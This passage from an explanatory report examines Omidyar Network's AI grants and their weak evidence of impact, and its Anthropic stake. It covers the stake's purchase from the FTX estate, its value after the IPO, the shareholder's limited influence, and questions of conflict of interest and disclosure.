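The link to Omidyar Network's money is much weaker. The foundation's grant list for 2024, the year the governor signed the law, doesn't name the Model Alliance, so the size, date and purpose of the firm's support are unclear. If most of the money came after the law passed, it could have helped the group enforce the law or campaign elsewhere, but it can't have helped win the vote. If it came earlier, judging its effect would still require knowing who else funded the campaign and what the campaign could have done without the firm. On the public evidence, Omidyar Network can fairly claim to have supported an effective group,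 but not a particular share of the credit for the law's passage.

Whistleblower Aid received a $150,000 grant in 2020 and later represented Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who released internal documents in 2021. The grant came before her case, but that doesn't show that the money paid for it, or that Haugen would have lacked a lawyer without the grant.

Many of the grants are also general operating support, which Omidyar Network's *Who We Are* describes as unrestricted money for an organisation's work. Groups usually prefer it because they can use it to pay rent and respond to events. But it makes results harder to attribute, since a $300,000 general grant to Data & Society pays for part of all the institute's work. Project grants are easier to track in principle. A reader could check whether Rochester's deepfake tools exist and whether journalists use them, but Omidyar Network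 doesn't publish that information alongside the grant.

Neither Omidyar Network nor any outsider appears to have published an evaluation of the AI grants as a group. The firm's policy page describes its partners' work and quotes two of them, but reports no outcomes. The announcements of the youth fund and Humanity AI similarly describe plans. The lack of reported outcomes is understandable for grants made in 2026, but the firm's generative AI program is three years old, long enough for a first account of what worked and what didn't.

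Favourable comment from the field is also weak evidence, because Omidyar Network funds so much of the field. In 2024 its foundation gave $100,000 to Brookings, which has argued for more open AI markets, and $150,000 to Public Knowledge, which advised on the Facebook antitrust paper. It gave $600,000 to the Center for American Progress, where Jawando used to work, including $150,000 for technology policy. The Associated Press received $250,000 for coverage of generative AI and later profiled Jawando. The firm also supports journalists through its Reporters in Residence program. These grants don't show that any grantee changed its views for money. Donors naturally pick groups they already agree with, so a grantee's agreement is weak evidence of the donor's influence.

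### Safety research, and the scale of the money

No grant in the 2024 return is for technical alignment research, which is work on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. The closest is $250,000 to EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open language models and studies how they work. The grant was for general support, so it could have paid for some alignment research, but the return doesn't show whether it did. Despite their name, the Collective Intelligence Project's "Alignment Assemblies" are forums where members of the public discuss how AI should be governed.

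The firm seems to have made this choice deliberately. Before announcing the $30 million, it commissioned focus groups. According to Axios, participants wanted immediate harms such as racial bias, deepfakes and the use of people's intellectual property to take priority over existential risk. The program adopted the same priorities. Focus groups can show what worries people, but they are a poor way to judge how likely a catastrophe is.

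In 2024 the foundation also paid the Aspen Institute $120,000, nearly as much as it gave AI Now, for a philosophy project called "Beyond EA". The initials aren't explained in the return, but they most likely stand for effective altruism, the movement whose donors have paid for much of the research on catastrophic AI risk.

Humanity AI is unlikely to fill the gap soon. Its security area could include dangerous AI systems, but its examples are more familiar. The open call excludes security and projects that are mainly research, though some technical work is eligible, such as audits, datasets and evaluations that focus on overlooked communities.

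Large AI safety funders spend far more than Omidyar Network. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the biggest. In 2026 it offered $10 million to $30 million through a single call for projects on health and economic wellbeing in a world that AI might transform, according to fundsforNGOs' *RFPs* (2026). The call is not for safety research, yet its budget is roughly three to nine times what Omidyar Network's foundation spent in 2024 on grants that name AI. A single grant could reach $10 million, about 25 times the foundation's largest AI grant in 2024.

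Omidyar Network has made community work a priority, but a much richer donor is also active there. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) reports that the foundation gave $50 million to 163 US nonprofits in October 2026, after launching a first fund of the same size in 2025. Recipients can spend the money as they like and don't have to use OpenAI's products. But that single round was more than twice what Omidyar Network's foundation awarded for all causes in 2025, and five times what Humanity AI has set aside for its open call.

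## What has it invested in, and does its Anthropic stake affect its independence?

Omidyar Network's best-known technology investment is a small stake in Anthropic. It paid $1.5 million for the shares in March 2024, and by early December 2026 they were worth about $60 million. The shares give the firm almost no say over Anthropic, and nobody has shown that they changed the firm's policy positions or its grantees' work. But the firm's financial interest in Anthropic is far larger than it was in 2024, and critics have started to ask about it.

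### Companies and funds

Omidyar Network has invested about $739 million in businesses. Most of that probably went to fields it has since left, such as microfinance and education, because it made most of its commitments before it turned to technology.

The firm buys shares in technology companies directly and also invests in venture capital funds, whose managers pick the companies. Its 2023 pledge on generative AI included money for such funds. Fund investors rarely get to question a company's founders, so direct stakes fit better with the firm's stated aim of influencing companies from the inside.

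When it announced its purchase of Anthropic shares, Omidyar Network (2024) said its investments in AI funds and companies would grow with the industry. Outsiders can't check how much they have grown because the LLC publishes no accounts. The Anthropic stake is much better documented, since the seller, price and number of shares are public.

### How it bought into Anthropic

ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat at the AI table* gives the fullest account of the purchase. Soon after OpenAI's board fired and rehired its chief executive in November 2023, Kubzansky learned that Anthropic was raising money. He called someone he knew there and asked whether the company would like a shareholder who was "there for the returns, but also for the impact considerations".

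He was apparently too late for that $750 million round, led by the venture firm Menlo Ventures. But Anthropic soon called back with another opportunity. The bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX had to sell its nearly 30 million Anthropic shares to repay its creditors.

Kubzansky immediately phoned Darren Walker, president of the Ford Foundation at the time, and then called the heads of nearly a dozen other foundations. Two foundations joined Omidyar Network, which put in $1.5 million. Ford put in $5 million and the Nathan Cummings Foundation $1 million.

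The three foundations together bought just under 250,000 shares for $7.5 million, or about $30 each. Omidyar Network announced that it bought "just under 50,000" of them, which is consistent with the $1.5 million it spent. The three foundations' purchase was less than 1% of the FTX sale, which raised $884 million in total.

Some of the other foundations were interested but couldn't get internal approval before the auction deadline. A couple pulled out because their staff doubted the purchase would do any good. Kubzansky recalled them asking about Anthropic, "What do they need our money for?"

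FTX's estate sold the shares, so none of the $7.5 million went to Anthropic. Other bidders would almost certainly have bought them otherwise. The purchase could therefore do good only if the new owners persuaded Anthropic to behave differently, or if their example attracted similar investors.

The foundations that did invest gave somewhat different reasons. Roy Swan, who ran Ford's mission investments, said "We're only in this to serve our mission", a purer motive than the one Kubzansky had pitched. Rey Ramsey, the president of Nathan Cummings, called the investment "the ultimate learning opportunity". Both foundations usually invest through fund managers and rarely buy shares in a single company.

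None of the three got special rights. They invested from their ordinary pools and signed no side letters, which are private agreements that give one investor extra terms. They only hoped Anthropic would consult them regularly and listen to their concerns.

### What the shares are worth

Anthropic split its stock ten for one on September 17, 2026, according to a company statement carried by Eastmoney (东方财富网, 2026), a Chinese financial news site. The split increased Omidyar Network's holding tenfold to just under 500,000 shares, bought at a split-adjusted price of about $3 each.

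Anthropic priced its initial public offering (IPO) at $83 a share on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026). The stock opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at $97.17 (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). It fell to about $85 the day after that (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*). By December 4, it was about 45% above the offer price (Fortune, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...*).

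| Date | Price per share | Value of Omidyar Network's stake |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 (adjusted for the split) | About $3 | $1.5 million |
| November 18, 2026, offer price | $83 | About $41.5 million |
| November 19, opening price | $111.50 | About $55.7 million |
| November 19, closing price | $97.17 | About $48.6 million |
| November 20, afternoon | About $85 | About $42.5 million |
| December 4 | About $120 | About $60 million |

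These values assume that the firm still owns all the shares. The $55 million figure that circulated in late November matches the value at the opening price on the first day of trading, which was well above that day's close.

Omidyar Network sold no shares in Anthropic's IPO. Existing holders sold 23,648,646 shares, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders sold about 3.38 million. The total is exactly seven times 3,378,378, so the founders' sales account for all of it. It is not publicly known whether Omidyar Network sold any shares privately before the IPO or has sold any on the market since.

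It may stay that way. The firm didn't say in its announcement whether the foundation or the LLC owns the shares. If the foundation does, a sale should eventually show up in its tax return, but the LLC would not have to report one.

The stake is substantial for Omidyar Network, though trivial for Anthropic. At the December 4 price, it was worth about two and a half times the grants the foundation awarded in 2025.

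### Can such a small shareholder change anything?

Quiroz-Gutierrez put Anthropic's value at around $1.1 trillion when the share price was $85, which implies roughly 13 billion shares. Omidyar Network therefore owns about one in every 26,000 shares.

Even a much larger outside shareholder would struggle to win a vote. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its IPO, explains how the company divides control. A Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board, and its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors, so they could outvote Omidyar Network even if every other shareholder sided with it.

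Omidyar Network knew much of this when it bought the shares. In its announcement, it praised the trust as "a buffer against direct investor influence", but also hoped that investors who shared the company's mission would help protect it. These ideas are in some tension, because a buffer against investors also limits the influence of well-meaning ones. The trust may also be weaker than Omidyar Network believed. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule it (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

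So any influence has to come through conversation. Kubzansky told ImpactAlpha he was "under no illusions" about how much the investors would get. He wanted to support the people inside Anthropic trying to hold it to its commitments, which a friendly shareholder could plausibly do without many votes.

He mainly asked that workers have "a seat at the table" when their employers bring in AI. He suggested that Anthropic give its business customers a toolkit of good practices. He accepted that AI would make some jobs redundant, but thought it could make others more valuable and better paid if workers had a say in the decision.

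There seems to be no public evidence that Anthropic produced such a toolkit because of the investors, or that the stake changed any other decision. The features that Omidyar Network praised in 2024, such as the trust and the written constitution that guides Anthropic's model Claude, already existed when Omidyar Network bought the shares, so the purchase didn't cause them. A donor that wants credit for influencing a company should be able to name at least one thing the company did differently, and Omidyar Network hasn't yet done so publicly, though useful private conversations may well have happened.

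### The risk of "impact washing"

A respected foundation that buys shares in a company improves the company's reputation. If the company then behaves badly, the foundation has helped it look better than it is, which critics call "impact washing". All three investors told ImpactAlpha that this was an obvious risk and that they were prepared to sell their shares if Anthropic failed to live up to its stated values.

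The investors don't seem to have published any test for what would count as failure, so it is hard to hold them to their promise. Anthropic relaxed its safety policy in February 2026, which gave them a plausible reason to leave, but its stand against the Pentagon in the same weeks gave them a reason to keep their shares. An investor could reasonably decide to stay after weighing the two events, but without a test, an investor could find a reason to stay after almost anything.

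Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's IPO filing closely, complained that it plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to "pay real costs for safety". Companies selling shares to the public have a reason to sound ordinary, so the filing may be a poor guide to what Anthropic would do in a crisis. Even so, a shareholder concerned with the mission ought to question it.

The IPO has also made it harder to recognize a sale of the stake as a protest. In 2024 the foundations would have had to find a private buyer and would have made little profit. Omidyar Network could now sell easily on the stock market and receive tens of millions of dollars, so a protest sale would look the same as a sale for profit unless the firm explained its reasons at the time.

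### Does the firm profit from the rules it promotes?

Omidyar Network endorses AI laws, funds groups that campaign for them, and owns part of a company that has to obey them. Much of this overlap is in California, where Anthropic has its headquarters. Omidyar Network's joint $25 million commitment in the state came in May 2024, two months after it bought its Anthropic stake. *National Funders Commit $25M* (2024), by Kapor Foundation, Omidyar Network and San Francisco Foundation, presented the commitment as a response to Governor Newsom's executive order on AI. A Pluribus News article described both Omidyar Network's later campaign for state AI bills and its Anthropic shares, but didn't allege a conflict.

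SB 53 is probably the critics' best example. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish how they handle serious risks, and Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025. When Newsom signed it later that month, Kubzansky praised it in a statement from Omidyar Network (2025), partly because clear rules would "reassure investors", a group that included his own firm. A company that already publishes safety policies also has less to fear from such a law than a rival that doesn't.

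Still, the timing suggests that the shares didn't drive the policy. Omidyar Network was already asking for stricter rules on technology companies in 2020, and it made its $30 million AI pledge three months before the FTX sale. Several of its other positions could cost Anthropic money. It funds open models that compete with closed ones like Claude, and it backed a law that stops companies from escaping liability by arguing that their AI acted on its own.

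The sums involved are also modest. A law that cut Anthropic's value by 1% would cost Omidyar Network about $600,000 on paper, which is what its foundation gave the Center for American Progress in 2024. Omidyar Network gives away tens of millions of dollars a year, which would be an unlikely way to try to make money from AI policy.

The stake could also bias the firm's choice of which companies to criticise, and this is harder to rule out. Omidyar Network signed a petition, described in a press release from the Economic Security Project, that asked California's attorney general to intervene as OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, planned to become a for-profit company. The petition had good reasons unrelated to Anthropic, since OpenAI had built up its assets under a promise to benefit humanity. The Teamsters and several other unions also signed, presumably not to benefit Anthropic.

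Anthropic's structure would be a fairer test of Omidyar Network's independence. In 2020, the firm questioned the use of dual-class shares to keep founders in control, and Anthropic's founders now have a similar arrangement. Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic worth about $316 billion combined, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, so Anthropic's success enriches some of the giants whose power Omidyar Network wants to limit. If the firm publicly criticized either fact, that would be good evidence that it can still judge Anthropic as it judges other companies.

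In a related complaint, the conservative news site The Daily Signal objected that the Collective Intelligence Project, one of three groups working with Anthropic on election safeguards, takes money from Omidyar Network and the Ford Foundation, which both own Anthropic shares. The article is mostly about the donors' left-leaning politics, but the funding could also create a financial conflict of interest, because the group might hesitate to embarrass a company its donors partly own. The article documents the funding but doesn't show that the group treated Anthropic leniently.

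### The Reporters in Residence dispute

In November 2026 the criticism extended to journalism. The blog ZeroHedge reported that the writer Jasmine Sun had joined New York Times Opinion after taking part in the firm's Reporters in Residence program earlier that year, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网, 2026). On the day Anthropic priced its IPO, the Times published Sun's essay on what Anthropic's employees believe about AI safety and whether the company can keep to its mission once it is public. ZeroHedge said the essay didn't mention Sun's link to the firm, an Anthropic shareholder.

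Strom (2026), a columnist at the conservative site HotAir, repeated the complaint under a headline about "Anthropic funding" for the new writer. That wording is misleading because the support came from a firm that owns a tiny fraction of Anthropic, and neither account gives evidence that Anthropic itself paid for anything.

Omidyar Network replied that its residents have full editorial control, according to ifeng. ifeng also noted that there was no direct evidence that an investor interfered with the essay. ZeroHedge's report contained no response from the Times. Omidyar Network had little to gain financially, since one essay is very unlikely to move the price of a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

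Editorial control doesn't settle whether readers should have known, because even a completely independent writer can have a connection that readers would want to weigh, especially in an essay about whether a company deserves trust. If the essay left it out, the Times and the writer were more responsible than Omidyar Network. But the firm could make such omissions less likely by requiring its residents to disclose that it owns Anthropic shares whenever they write about AI companies. ImpactAlpha made a similar disclosure in its article on the purchase, telling readers that Omidyar Network and Ford had sponsored several of its projects.
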